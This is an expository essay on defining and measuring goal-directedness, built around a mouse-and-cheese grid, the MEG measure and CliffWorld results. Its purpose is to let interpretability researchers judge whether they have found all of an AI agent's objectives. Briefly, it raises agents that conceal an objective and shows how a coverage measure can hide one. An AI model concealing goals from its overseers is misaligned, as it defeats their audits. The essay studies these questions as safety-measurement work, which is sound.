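# What Counts as Goal-Directed Behavior When Measuring How Much an Agent's Known Objectives Explain

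## What does it mean to say that known objectives explain an agent's behavior?

Goal-directed behavior is behavior that an agent selects for the outcome it brings about. Psychologists study it in animals and people, philosophers ask when we are justified in saying that a system has goals, and AI researchers have more recently tried to measure it in software. Safety is one reason for the AI work, because a system that pursues an objective nobody intended could do harm. Interpretability researchers, who study the internal workings of trained neural networks, would therefore like to find a system's objectives and be able to say that they have found them all. That claim is hard to make precise because what the objectives must account for depends on what counts as goal-directed.

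*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) uses the example of a mouse at the center of a small grid, with a piece of cheese to its left or right with equal probability. The mouse sees where the cheese is, then moves left or right. The mouse is the agent, the thing that acts. Its policy is the rule that gives its action in each situation, and the rule may involve chance. One mouse might always move toward the cheese, while another does so with probability 0.8. A utility function assigns a number to each outcome, here +1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it. The mouse that always moves toward the cheese averages 1 per trial, the 0.8 mouse averages 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, and a mouse that moves at random averages 0. Getting the cheese is one of the mouse's objectives, or goals, if the mouse chooses its actions in order to get it.

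A mouse can also go to the cheese out of habit or by following a heuristic. If the cheese has been on the right for the last five hundred trials, the mouse may turn right whenever it enters the grid. This is a habit, a response that the situation triggers and that persists when the cheese moves to the left or the mouse is too full to want it. A heuristic is a simple rule that responds to present cues and often serves an objective without the mouse working out any consequences. For example, the mouse might just follow the stronger smell, which would lead it just as surely to a rag rubbed with cheddar.

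*Foundations of human spatial problem solving* distinguishes rules from goals by what counts as an error. Under a rule, an error is a failure to produce the response that the stimulus calls for, whatever happens afterward. Under a goal, an error is a failure to reach the desired end state, which the agent can detect and correct. A mouse that follows the smell of cheese to a rag has made an error if its goal was to get cheese, but not if its rule was to follow the smell. As long as the cheese stays on the right and there is no scented rag, a mouse seeking cheese, a mouse that turns right out of habit and a mouse following the smell all make the same moves, so telling them apart takes a special experiment.

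### Coverage as a fraction

A claim that known objectives explain an agent's behavior is a claim about a share:

$$\text{coverage} = \frac{\text{behavior that the identified objectives explain}}{\text{behavior that had to be explained}}$$

The numerator gets most of the attention, because identifying objectives is the difficult scientific work. The denominator can move the figure just as much.

Explanations of image classifiers can also be measured by the share of behavior they account for, and that share is easier to define. *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues, 2026) looks for minimal sets of concepts that suffice for a classifier's answer. For example, "harbour" alone may be enough to keep the label "ship". Across a collection of images, the paper finds that a few short explanations account for the model's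 output on a large majority of them. The user first specifies which behavior to explain, such as ship pictures that the model labeled correctly, and anyone can check which pictures belong. An agent's actions carry no such label, so somebody has to decide which of them were aimed at a goal.

Three different claims tend to run together at this point:

1. The known objectives explain most of what the agent does.
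2. The known objectives explain all of the agent's goal-directed behavior.
3. The agent has no objectives besides the known ones.

Known objectives can explain all of an agent's goal-directed behavior without explaining most of what it does. Suppose a mouse makes 100 moves. Thirty take it toward cheese, and the other 70 are twitches and laps along the wall that it would have made without any cheese. Getting cheese explains all 30 goal-directed moves, but only 30% of the mouse's moves overall.

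The gap can also open in the other direction. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had the language model GPT-OSS-20B navigate grid worlds to reach a goal square. In one version, the grid also contained a key but no door for it to open. On average, 97.2% of the agent's moves were optimal for reaching the goal square, so the known objective explained nearly all of its behavior. Of the moves that were not optimal, 75% went toward the key, though some of these would have gone that way by chance. If heading for a useless key counts as pursuing a goal, then the known objective does not explain all of the agent's goal-directed behavior. Arghal and colleagues conjecture that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games, which sounds more like a heuristic, but the 97.2% figure is the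 same either way.

Known objectives can explain all of an agent's observed goal-directed behavior even if the agent has other objectives. An example from Dennett (1971), *Intentional Systems*, illustrates this, although Dennett used it for another purpose. A mouse sees a cat at one mousehole and cheese at another, and predictably goes to the cheese. The natural explanation is that it wants to eat the cheese and avoid the cat. But a researcher who knows only about the desire for cheese can explain the choice completely, even over a thousand trials, as long as the cat is always at the other hole. If the cat never appears, the record contains no evidence of the desire to avoid it.

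Something similar happened in another grid that Arghal and colleagues built, where two routes to the goal were equally short and a useless key lay on one of them. The agent picked up the key in 67.3% of runs. Taking the key's route does not lower the score, which only measures whether each move was optimal for the goal. The score was in fact slightly higher with the key (76.0%) than in a matched grid without it (74.3%), but the difference was well within the spread between runs. The score could not detect whatever drew the agent to the key. An objective that an agent has reason to conceal is a harder case of the same problem.

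### The circular denominator

Suppose a researcher counts a move as goal-directed only when it serves an objective she has identified. Every move in the denominator is then also in the numerator, so coverage is 100%. This holds for "get the cheese", but also for "get to the right-hand side", which is a false account of the cheese-seeking mouse. Under that objective, only moves to the right count as goal-directed, and all of them serve it. Coverage measured this way therefore can't be used to distinguish a true objective from a false one.

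Probably nobody would write down a circular definition like that. The circularity comes in later, when a researcher classifies the leftover moves as noise or distraction because no known objective accounts for them. If she classifies the moves toward the useless key as distraction, coverage reaches 100%, but if she classifies them as pursuit of the key, it doesn't. So to leave a move out of the denominator, she needs a reason that she could have given before she knew what the objectives were.

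Samengo (2017), in *The role of the observer in goal-directed behavior*, characterizes behavior as goal-directed when a large number of starting states all lead to the same final state, typically with the agent getting around obstacles on the way. For example, a football that starts anywhere in the stadium ends up in the goal. An observer could test a mouse for this without knowing about any cheese, by starting it from different squares, blocking the straight path, and seeing whether it keeps ending up in one place before looking at what is there. Convergence alone is too weak a test, since a mouse with a fixed habit of turning right also ends up at the right-hand wall from every square in its row. Obstacles are better at telling the two apart, because a barrier in that row would leave the habitual mouse stuck behind it.

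### Dennett's intentional stance

The most influential account of when to credit a system with goals is Dennett's, which he illustrates with three ways to predict a chess computer's moves. Someone who knows the program can follow its instructions, which is the design stance. Someone could in principle trace the machine's electrical states instead, which is the physical stance, but this is hopeless in practice. An opponent who can do neither can still take the intentional stance, which means working out the best move given the rules, the goal of checkmate and the information the machine has, and expecting the machine to make it. Dennett defines an intentional system as anything whose behavior one can, at least sometimes, predict and explain in this way. He says explicitly that the definition does not require the computer really to have beliefs and desires.

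This idea is attractive as a way to define the denominator, the total goal-directed behavior that known objectives might explain. It counts behavior as goal-directed if assuming some goal helps predict it. The definition isn't circular, because we can try any goal, not just the known ones. MacDermott and colleagues have turned the idea into a measure called maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG).

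This definition also has a drawback, which is that how much an objective explains depends on who is predicting. For Dennett, a thing is an intentional system only in relation to the strategies of someone trying to predict it, and the choice of stance is pragmatic. The same person can take the intentional stance as a computer's opponent and the physical stance as its repairman. Someone who knows that the mouse habitually turns right doesn't need the cheese to predict its behavior, but a newcomer might. *Grokking the Intentional Stance*, a summary of Dennett's position, grants that no observer-independent fact settles whether a system is an agent, but holds that there is an objective fact about how well the stance models the system's behavior from a given observer's point of view. A coverage figure under this definition is therefore meaningful as long as it comes with a description of the predictor,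 particularly what else the predictor knew.

The other problem affects the numerator, and it seems the more troublesome of the two. Dennett notes that when an intentional prediction fails, people first adjust the beliefs or the weights on the goals, and only later doubt the system's rationality. If a mouse goes left, away from the cheese, they conclude that it didn't see the cheese. With enough of these adjustments, a researcher could explain any unexpected move by an objective she already knows. Dennett accepts that ascriptions of belief and desire depend on each other, and he constrains them using the creature's survival needs, the regularities of its behavior and the assumption that natural selection has designed it well. A trained network has no evolved needs, so ascriptions to AI systems are less constrained.

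### Behavior or mechanism

Dennett's account rests on behavior alone. His *Precis of the intentional stance* (1988) counts any system that can be predicted by attributing beliefs and desires to it as an intentional system, "whatever its innards". Much of psychology and neuroscience takes the opposite view. *The why, what, where, when and how of goal-directed choice* counts an action as goal-directed only if the agent displays knowledge of what its actions cause in the current situation, and selects and regulates its behavior using internal representations of the outcomes it wants. *GOALIATH*, a theory of goal-directed behavior, cites two similar criteria from the psychologists Heyes and Dickinson. The belief criterion requires evidence that the agent knows how behavior and outcome are related, and the desire criterion requires evidence that it wants the outcome.

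A behavioral definition of goal-directedness and one that requires a representation of the outcome can disagree completely about the same moves. Two mice could behave identically in a grid even though one pictures itself eating the cheese and picks the direction that leads there, while the other follows a two-line table (cheese left, go left; cheese right, go right). On the behavioral definition, both make only goal-directed moves, and "get the cheese" covers 100% of them. On the representational definition, the second mouse makes no goal-directed moves, so the denominator is zero and its coverage is undefined. *Goal-Directedness*, a reference page on the online forum LessWrong, uses the term "implicit goal-directedness" for a policy that, like the second mouse's, brings the world to a certain state without explicitly representing that state. Conversely, a goal can be represented, at least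 in words, with no behavior for it to explain. *On Having a Goal* gives the example of a person who talks about walking to the city center and doesn't go.

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, think that neither approach can deliver an objective measurement. In one of their arguments, the same mouse might want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or an end to its hunger, and we cannot tell which from its behavior in the grid. Looking inside the mouse may not help either, because different mechanisms can implement the same goal, and because part of a goal may lie outside the agent. For example, a mouse that searches for cheese may be aware only of searching for something yellow. They conclude that a measure of goal-directedness shows how well a formal model fits a system, not an underlying property of the system.

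Coverage depends partly on the environment. "Get the cheese" and "stop being hungry" both explain every move in a grid where cheese is the only food. If there is also grain in one corner, "get the cheese" may explain much less. This limits what we can conclude from a single coverage figure, but the figure isn't arbitrary, because anyone who states the goal, the grid and the definition can recompute it.

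### What a definition should deliver

Writers in philosophy, psychology and AI alignment (the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals that people intend) rarely agree on a definition of goal-directedness, but they keep returning to the same five properties. A definition used to supply a denominator should capture all five or give a good reason for leaving any out.

A definition of goal-directed behavior should restrict what can be a goal. Rohin Shah, an AI alignment researcher, has argued that any behavior maximizes some utility function, such as one that assigns 1 to the exact history that occurred and 0 to every other. Without such a restriction, a twitching mouse would count as perfectly pursuing the goal of twitching, and the denominator would include everything the agent does.

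Goals should also have explanatory value, meaning that crediting the system with a goal should predict its behavior more accurately, or with less work, than a mechanical account does. The advantage should grow as the system becomes more goal-directed. This is Dennett's condition, and it needs to be strict because people see goals very readily. Users of ELIZA, an early chatbot that picked out keywords and turned sentences back into questions, quickly became attached to it.

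A goal-directed system also generalizes, meaning that it adapts to keep pursuing its goal when the environment changes. If the cheese moves, the mouse that wants it follows, while the mouse with the habit turns right as before. Generalization separates goals from habits better than any of the other properties, but a record from a single unchanging grid cannot show it.

Fewer accounts of goal-directed behavior include far-sightedness, the tendency to take long-term consequences into account. Alignment researchers include it because many of the dangers they worry about involve long-term plans. Dennett and the psychologists don't, because they think an agent that looks one step ahead can still have a goal. A researcher who requires far-sightedness removes every short-range pursuit from the denominator, including any that her known objectives fail to explain.

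The remaining property is efficiency. The more goal-directed a system is, the more directly it should pursue its goal. Efficiency is easy to confuse with ability. A weak chess player can want to win as much as a strong one, so a definition should require only enough ability for the goal to show in the system's behavior.

All five tests apply to whole systems, but measuring coverage requires classifying individual moves. A mouse may adapt, plan and go straight for the cheese, yet still use half its moves on laps along the wall. To say that its known objectives explain all of its goal-directed behavior, a researcher has to decide which moves are goal-directed. A definition can pass all five tests for the mouse as a whole without telling her how to do that.

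## Is behavior goal-directed whenever a goal predicts it?

A researcher could take a rule for sorting moves straight from Dennett and count a move as goal-directed if some goal predicts it. But if any behavior maximizes some utility function, as Shah argues, then some goal predicts every move. He gives the construction in *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior*. Take any policy, and let $h$ stand for everything that has happened so far and $a$ for the next action. Then define

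$$U(h,a) = \begin{cases}1 & \text{if the policy takes action } a \text{ after history } h\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

An agent that follows the policy gets a reward of 1 from $U$ at every step, and an agent that departs from it gets less, so following the policy perfectly maximizes $U$. For example, if a mouse twitches, runs into the wall and then sneezes, $U$ rewards twitching, then hitting the wall, then sneezing.

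Shah was answering an argument about highly intelligent AI systems. Coherence theorems show that an agent that doesn't maximize expected utility follows a dominated strategy, meaning that some other strategy never does worse and sometimes does better. According to this argument, a highly intelligent agent would not miss such an improvement, so it must maximize expected utility, which would be dangerous if its utility function were even slightly wrong. Shah replies that every agent maximizes some utility function, so knowing that an AI system does so gives us no evidence about whether it has goals.

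Shah gives three examples of agents that maximize a utility function but, in his view, pursue no goal: a robot that twitches constantly, an agent that always picks the action whose name starts with "A", and an agent that follows a randomly generated list of actions. He grants that his notion of a goal rests on intuition. He also thinks that such agents could be intelligent. For example, the twitching robot might contain a part that predicts the future very accurately but doesn't influence what the robot does. *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept* (2019), a reply to Shah, argues that he is broadly correct but that the issue is more complex than he suggests.

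Because of Shah's construction, the simple rule can't define the denominator. If any utility function counts as a goal, then all 100 of the mouse's moves are goal-directed, including the 70 twitches and laps as well as the 30 moves toward cheese, and the coverage of getting cheese drops from 100% to 30%. The numerator is also unreliable, because a researcher could present Shah's $U$ as an objective she has identified and claim 100% coverage.

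### Ruling out trivial goals

One remedy is to let the utility function depend only on the state of the world, such as which square the mouse is on or whether it has cheese, and not on the agent's actions. Some behavior then no longer counts as goal-directed, such as a mouse running clockwise laps around a ring of squares forever. No goal of this kind singles out the laps, because whatever value the mouse puts on each square, it would do at least as well in the long run by staying around the squares it values most.

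The remedy fails if the utility function can depend on the whole sequence of squares. In a grid without accidents, you can infer every move from the sequence, so Shah's construction works again. A utility function over single snapshots of the world avoids this, but as Shah points out, snapshots can't capture everything we care about. For example, a hiker who wants to climb a mountain would not be satisfied with a helicopter ride to the summit.

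A researcher can also restrict the candidate goals to a list, such as food, warmth and safety for a mouse. The list has to include more than the objectives she has already identified, or the denominator is circular again. It also has to include the agent's actual goal, which is hard to guarantee if that goal is unfamiliar.

The other remedy is to penalize complex goals. The utility function that rewards a twitch, a collision and a sneeze gets longer with every move it has to predict, while "get the cheese" stays the same length. Shah thinks that a utility function must be fairly simple if an agent explicitly represents it, and that simple utility functions are particularly likely to lead to goal-directed behavior. A complexity penalty rules out the agent that follows a random list, but not the one that always picks "A", because "pick A" is even shorter than "get the cheese". Ruling out that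 agent requires comparing goals with simple rules as well as with other goals.

### How MEG scores a mouse

MacDermott and colleagues use the first remedy in their measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), though they mention the complexity penalty as an alternative. MEG is a matter of degree. It measures how much better we can predict an agent's actions by assuming it pursues a given goal than by guessing at random. The calculation has four steps:

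1. Choose the decision to explain (the mouse's move), a target variable (whether it gets the cheese) and a utility function over the target (+1 for cheese, −1 for none).
2. For each average utility that the agent could attain, find the most random policy that attains it.
3. Among those policies, find the one that best predicts what the agent actually does.
4. Subtract the score of a uniform random guess.

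The name comes from the second step. Entropy measures how unpredictable a policy is, and the principle of maximum entropy is to choose the most unpredictable policy that fits the facts, because any other choice would build in an assumption we have no grounds for. The only fact used here is how well the agent does. For example, a mouse that reaches the cheese 80% of the time averages 0.6. It could do this by going to the cheese with probability 0.8 on either side, or with probability 0.9 when the cheese is on the left and 0.7 when it is on the right. The first policy has an entropy of 0.50 and the second 0.47 (using natural logarithms). So the first is the model of a mouse that wants cheese and is this good at getting it, since wanting cheese gives no reason to favor the left.

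In a single decision, the most random policy for a given average utility always has the same form:

$$\pi_\beta(d \mid s) = \frac{\exp(\beta \cdot \mathbb{E}[U \mid d, s])}{\sum_{d'} \exp(\beta \cdot \mathbb{E}[U \mid d', s])}$$

Here $s$ is the situation, $d$ is a possible move, and $\beta$ is the rationality parameter. With $\beta = 0$ the mouse moves at random, and as $\beta$ grows it goes to the cheese more reliably. So to find the best prediction, we only need to find the best $\beta$.

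Moving toward the cheese has utility 1 and moving away has utility −1, so the model mouse goes to the cheese with probability $e^{\beta}/(e^{\beta}+e^{-\beta})$. This equals 0.8 when $e^{2\beta} = 4$, that is, when $\beta = \log 2 \approx 0.69$. The model then assigns probability 0.8 to the moves the real mouse makes 80% of the time and 0.2 to the others, so the average log-probability of its predictions is

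$$0.8 \log 0.8 + 0.2 \log 0.2 \approx -0.50$$

A random guess assigns probability 0.5 to every move, so its average log-probability is $\log 0.5 \approx -0.69$. The mouse's MEG is the best prediction's average minus this, $-0.50 - (-0.69) = 0.19$. If a mouse always goes to the cheese, the best $\beta$ is infinite and the prediction has a log-probability of 0, so MEG is 0.69, the highest possible for a choice between two moves.

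The same formula gives the scores of other mice:

| Probability of going to the cheese | Best $\beta$ | MEG | Share of the maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | −0.69 | 0.19 | 28% |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| 0.6 | 0.20 | 0.02 | 3% |
| 0.8 | 0.69 | 0.19 | 28% |
| 0.9 | 1.10 | 0.37 | 53% |
| 1.0 | ∞ | 0.69 | 100% |

A mouse that reaches the cheese 80% of the time gets only 28% of the maximum MEG, so MEG is better understood as an amount of evidence than as a share of moves. Over 100 trials, this mouse's score adds up to about 19, which means that its record is typically a couple of hundred million times more probable if it wants cheese and is fairly good at getting it than if it moves at random. For a mouse that reaches the cheese 60% of the time, the record is typically seven to eight times more probable. Because evidence accumulates, an agent that makes more decisions, or has more options at each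 one, can get a higher score, so raw scores from different environments are hard to compare.

When an agent makes several moves in a row, the formula must account for how the value of each move depends on what the agent does afterward. The calculation works backward from the last move. Each move's value is its immediate utility plus the value of the situation it leads to, assuming the agent keeps choosing imperfectly with the same $\beta$. To fit $\beta$, a computer raises it when the real agent gets more utility on average than the model and lowers it when the agent gets less, stopping when the averages match. There is only one best fit.

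The worry about Dennett's approach is that a researcher can explain any unexpected move by adjusting the agent's beliefs. MEG avoids this problem because it has only one number to fit. If the mouse goes left when the cheese is on the right, the researcher can't attribute the move to a belief that the cheese was on the left, so it counts against the prediction. As a result, MEG also underrates an agent that pursues its goal sensibly on the basis of a false belief.

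### Properties of the score

MEG grew out of inverse reinforcement learning, which infers an agent's goal from its behavior. The version that MacDermott and colleagues adapt finds the best utility function among weighted sums of chosen features, but it has no natural way to score a utility function proposed in advance. Plugging one into the formula with $\beta = 1$ makes the result depend on the units. For the mouse that always goes to the cheese, the average log-probability is −0.13 if cheese is worth 1 and −0.018 if it is worth 2, even though the mouse behaves the same way in both cases. Under MEG, doubling the utilities halves the best $\beta$, so the predictions and the score stay the same. Adding a constant to the utilities doesn't change them either.

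Multiplying the utilities by a negative number also leaves the score unchanged, which is why the mouse that goes to the cheese with probability 0.2 scores 0.19 in the table. It avoids the cheese as reliably as the 0.8 mouse seeks it, and its best $\beta$ is negative. MacDermott and colleagues defend this on the grounds that MEG measures how unlikely it is that an agent's performance is an accident, and consistent failure is as unlikely as consistent success. For anyone who disagrees, they suggest making the score negative when the agent does worse than random. A coverage measure needs this fix, because otherwise a researcher who thinks a mouse wants the cheese when it is avoiding it would get the same score as one who has the mouse's goal right.

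MEG is zero for any goal that the agent can't affect. If the mouse's moves have no influence on the weather, all its policies do equally well at bringing about sunshine. The most random of these is the uniform policy, so the hypothesis that the mouse wants sunshine predicts its moves no better than chance. The same is true of any goal that happens to correlate with the mouse's moves without depending on them.

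### When nobody knows the goal

So far we have needed a particular utility function to test. MacDermott and colleagues extend MEG to a whole class of utility functions by taking the highest score that any member achieves. They call this unknown-utility MEG, and the single-function version known-utility MEG. One natural class contains every utility function over a chosen set of target variables. Suppose the only target is whether the mouse gets the cheese. Because scale doesn't matter, the class then has effectively three members: wanting the cheese, wanting to avoid it, and not caring.

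This suggests measuring coverage by dividing known-utility MEG for the identified objective by unknown-utility MEG for a broad class of goals. If a researcher has identified several objectives, the numerator can be the best score among weighted combinations of them. The denominator isn't circular because the class of goals is broad.

The measure gives a sensible result for the lopsided mouse, which goes to the cheese with probability 0.9 when the cheese is on the left and 0.7 when it is on the right. Wanting cheese scores 0.19, as it does for any mouse that succeeds 80% of the time. If the class includes goals that combine getting cheese with being on the left, the best of them predicts the mouse's probabilities exactly and scores 0.23. Coverage is therefore 86%, and the missing 14% reflects the preference for the left, which the known objective doesn't explain. We can't tell from this figure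 whether that preference is a goal or a habit.

An intermediate step can also score at least as well as the final goal. MacDermott and colleagues prove this for cases where the agent's actions affect the goal only through the intermediate step. For example, if the mouse can influence whether it eats only by reaching a certain square, then it scores at least as high for some goal about squares as for any goal about eating. They see this as an advantage, since an agent with goals for next week must show signs of goal-directedness about tomorrow. But it can mislead a researcher measuring coverage, who may get a perfect figure after finding only the intermediate step, with no idea what the agent wants it for.

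### CliffWorld

MacDermott and colleagues tested both versions of MEG in CliffWorld, a 4 by 10 grid. The agent starts in the top left corner and must reach the top right, with a cliff along the top row between them. With probability 0.3, wind pushes it one square further up than it intended. The agent gets +10 on the goal square, −10 on a cliff square and −1 anywhere else. For known-utility MEG, they used these rewards as the utility function. For unknown-utility MEG, they trained a small neural network to find the utility function over squares that best predicted the agent's moves.

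One experiment made the task easier by extending the goal region from one square to two, three and four. For each length, a policy that was optimal for the reward was scored. The scores below are totals over a run, so they are much higher than the mouse's, and the last column is the ratio of the two.

| Squares in the goal region | Known-utility MEG | Unknown-utility MEG | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
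| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 ± 2.6 | 110% |
| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 ± 0.5 | 67% |
| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 ± 0.5 | 50% |
| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 ± 0.6 | 53% |

Known-utility MEG falls by about half as the goal region grows, although it rises slightly at the last step. MacDermott and colleagues explain that when more policies do well on a reward, doing well is weaker evidence that the agent was trying. Unknown-utility MEG stays high because the optimal policy always heads for the nearest goal squares, so a utility function that rewards only those squares predicts its moves better than the true reward does.

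MacDermott and colleagues don't use the ratio as a measure of coverage, so reading it that way is an inference from their figures. Each of these policies is optimal for the reward, and the researcher knows the reward exactly, yet coverage is only 50% when the goal region has three squares. To see why, suppose a mouse can move to any of four squares, two of which contain cheese, and it always goes to the same one of those two. Wanting cheese predicts that it will pick one of the two at random, for a score of $\log 4 - \log 2 \approx 0.69$. Wanting that particular square predicts the choice perfectly and scores $\log 4 \approx 1.39$. The goal of getting cheese therefore has a coverage of 50%, even if cheese is all the mouse cares about and it picks between the two pieces out of habit.

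A researcher could try to repair the measure by giving the known objective credit for any narrower version of itself, so that "get to the nearest goal squares" counts as "get to the goal". In CliffWorld, this would bring coverage back to about 100%. But it can also hide an objective. In Arghal and colleagues' grid with two equally short routes, the agent tended to take the one with the useless key. "Reach the goal by the route with the key" is a narrower version of "reach the goal", so the researcher would credit the known objective with whatever drew the agent to the key.

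The 110% in the first row is a different kind of error. If the class of utility functions includes the true reward, the best score in the class is at least as high as the true reward's score, so the ratio can't exceed 100%. But training the neural network may not find the best utility function, so the measured best score is only a lower bound. An incomplete search therefore makes the denominator too small and coverage too high. Overestimating coverage is the more worrying error for anyone using the figure to show that no objectives are missing.

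In the other experiment, the agent followed a good policy but made a random move with probability $\varepsilon$.

| $\varepsilon$ | Known-utility MEG | Unknown-utility MEG |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.4 | 26.1 ± 0.11 |
| 0.2 | 1.5 | 17.4 ± 0.2 |
| 0.3 | 0.95 | 11.0 ± 0.25 |
| 0.4 | 0.50 | 6.2 ± 0.08 |
| 0.5 | 0.20 | 2.9 ± 0.06 |
| 0.6 | 0.04 | 1.0 ± 0.003 |
| 0.7 | 0.003 | 0.10 ± 0.002 |
| 0.8 | 0.001 | 0.10 ± 0.003 |
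| 0.9 | 0.008 | 0.091 ± 0.007 |

Both scores drop toward zero as the agent becomes more random, as they should, but their ratio behaves strangely. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the agent acts on its policy at least nine times out of ten, but the true reward scores only 2.4 against 26.1 for the best utility function the network found, so coverage would be 9%.

The likely reason is that MEG assumes an agent with a given $\beta$ makes minor mistakes more often than serious ones. An agent that slips at random is as likely to step off a cliff as to take a harmless detour. Accounting for the falls requires a low $\beta$, but a low $\beta$ predicts far more bad moves elsewhere than the agent makes. A utility function that penalizes the cliff less fits better, so such an agent can look as though it is pursuing a different goal. The values in the last three rows are too close to zero to support any conclusion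 about the ratio.

### A habit that reaches the cheese

MEG excludes goals that depend on the agent's own actions, but it doesn't exclude habits. If the cheese is always on the right, a mouse that always turns right scores 0.69 for the goal of getting cheese, the same as a mouse that looks where the cheese is and goes there. Coverage is 100%, so the researcher reports that she has explained all of the mouse's goal-directed behavior, even though the mouse may not have a goal.

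The habit and the goal separate only when the cheese is sometimes on the left:

| Trials with the cheese on the right | Score of the mouse that always turns right | Score of the mouse that goes to the cheese |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0.69 |
| 80% | 0.19 | 0.69 |
| 90% | 0.37 | 0.69 |
| 100% | 0.69 | 0.69 |

When the cheese is equally likely to be on either side, the habit correctly scores zero for wanting cheese. However, the denominator of coverage depends on which goals the researcher allows. If she allows only goals about cheese, the denominator is also zero and coverage is undefined. If she adds goals about where the mouse ends up, "be on the right" scores 0.69. Coverage is then 0%, and the habit counts toward the denominator just as an objective she had failed to identify would.

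MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge both weaknesses. MEG depends heavily on the choice of variables. Any deterministic policy gets the maximum score with respect to its own actions, so computing the MEG of a language model with respect to the text it writes would be pointless. The score may also be misleadingly low if nobody measures the variable the agent cares about. They conclude that a lack of evidence for goal-directedness "does not necessarily mean a lack of goal-directedness".

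The score also depends on how finely the researcher divides the outcomes. With four squares and two pieces of cheese, recording only whether the mouse got cheese gives a maximum of 0.69, while recording the square gives 1.39. Neither description is wrong, but they give different denominators for a score divided by its maximum.

MEG also measures how well a goal predicts behavior only in the situations the agent encounters. MacDermott and colleagues point out that two almost identical policies can therefore get very different scores if they take different actions at the start. Imagine two mice that would both go straight to the cheese in a corridor but wander aimlessly in an open field. If one enters the corridor and the other enters the field, their scores will be very different, although their policies differ in only one move.

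MacDermott and colleagues suggest that interventions might distinguish true goals from spurious ones that happen to fit particular situations. Moving the cheese, for example, would separate a mouse that seeks it from one that always turns right. An earlier algorithm by Kenton and colleagues uses such changes to identify agents as systems that adapt when the mechanism of their environment changes. MacDermott and colleagues object that its result depends on which variables a researcher labels as mechanisms, and that it gives only a yes or a no. They leave extending MEG to interventions for future work.

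To calculate MEG, even for situations the agent encounters, a researcher needs both recorded behavior and the ability to run other policies in the same environment, because the prediction for a goal depends on what would have happened after moves the agent didn't make. Running other policies is easy in a grid but hard for an AI system working on the open internet.

### What a score of zero means

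Rajcic and Søgaard argue that definitions like MEG fail when an agent can't influence its goal, because random behavior is then indistinguishable from the best possible behavior. Their examples are a mouse in a grid with no cheese, a stone that craves cheese but can't move, and a mouse facing a black hole that swallows it whichever way it goes. In the last case, all the mouse's moves are equally good ways of reaching the black hole, which leaves open whether the mouse is pursuing it.

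MacDermott and colleagues' result about goals that the agent can't affect gives the first two cases a score of zero. Rajcic and Søgaard accept that it may settle the case of the stone, but they are less sure about the black hole, because it depends on what "affecting" the utility function means. The mouse's move changes its path but not the outcome. By definition, MEG is still zero, because every policy attains the same utility, so the most random policy is uniform and the goal predicts the mouse's move no better than chance. The score changes only if the researcher describes the outcome more finely, for instance by recording the side from which the mouse fell in, so Rajcic and Søgaard are right that the result then depends on the description.

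A mouse in a grid without cheese has a MEG of zero for the goal of getting cheese, but it doesn't follow that the mouse lacks that goal. Every possible behavior in that grid scores zero, so zero is also the highest possible score. By that standard, every mouse in the grid is equally goal-directed toward cheese.

The point matters little for a mouse wandering at random, since a goal that predicts nothing adds nothing to the numerator or denominator of the coverage fraction. It matters more if the mouse hasn't learned that the cheese is gone and searches the squares one by one. "Get the cheese" scores zero, because no policy in this grid can get any, while a goal such as "get to the far corner" may score well if the search tends to end there. If it does, coverage will be 0% even for a researcher who has correctly identified what the mouse wants, because MEG scores a goal by what the mouse's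 moves could actually achieve, not by what the mouse had reason to expect.

Rajcic and Søgaard see a possible remedy in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025), which compares an agent's performance with what it could achieve by fully using its abilities. This comparison helps to distinguish a weak mouse from an unwilling one. It can't help when the grid has no cheese, because a mouse that fully used its abilities would achieve no more than one that moved randomly.

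### Narrower goals and other mice

Rajcic and Søgaard make a point that is harder to answer: behavior in the grid can't show whether the mouse wants this piece of cheese or any cheese. More formally, they ask how to tell a goal described by a list of conditions from a goal described by the same list plus one more. With MEG, the researcher can answer this by scoring both descriptions and comparing them, but the answer can be wrong. In CliffWorld, the narrower goal of reaching the nearest squares scored higher than the true reward. A narrower goal will tend to score higher whenever an agent has several good options and consistently picks one.

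Testing the mouse in more varied situations would help with some versions of the problem. If the mouse still comes running when cream cheese replaces the cheddar, it didn't want only cheddar. But each test settles one condition and leaves others open. Rajcic and Søgaard ask whether legally owning the cheese would satisfy a goal of obtaining it, and experiments with mice are unlikely to settle that. The practical response is to fix the level of detail before measuring, for instance by counting different kinds of cheese as the same outcome. The coverage figure then depends on that decision.

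Their other main objection concerns environments with more than one agent. Suppose two mice can each smell the cheese and choose their moves at the same time. If they are competing, the best move for one depends on what the other will do, which depends on what the other expects. Even if one mouse can watch its rival go first, it may not know why the rival heads away from the cheese. The rival may be bluffing, or it may just have a poor sense of smell. The causal diagram for such a situation contains a loop, and the standard calculations assume there are none. Methods from game theory can deal with the loop, but Rajcic and Søgaard note that the computation grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions.

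The objection is more serious for predicting what the mice will do than for scoring what one of them did. A researcher can record how the second mouse behaves and treat it as part of the environment, like the wind in CliffWorld, which makes MEG for the first mouse well defined. The score will hold only while the second mouse keeps behaving the same way, and in a competition it probably won't. Bluffing is a particular problem, because an agent's bluffs away from the cheese will count against the goal that explains them unless the model includes the rival's reaction.

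Rajcic and Søgaard would rather observe agents in realistic simulations than try to measure their goals, but they don't think the measures are misguided, and they ask researchers to state the assumptions behind them. *The Veto Variable* (2026), a paper about human override of AI systems, uses a similar point to defend measures defined relative to a candidate utility function. It argues that these measures do involve interpretation but make it explicit.

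The paper assumes that an agent's behavior is well approximated by maximizing some objective function, which may be explicit, learned or emergent. Shah's construction supplies such a function for the twitching robot, so the assumption rules out no behavior until someone specifies which candidate functions are allowed.

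## When does a simple rule explain behavior better than a goal?

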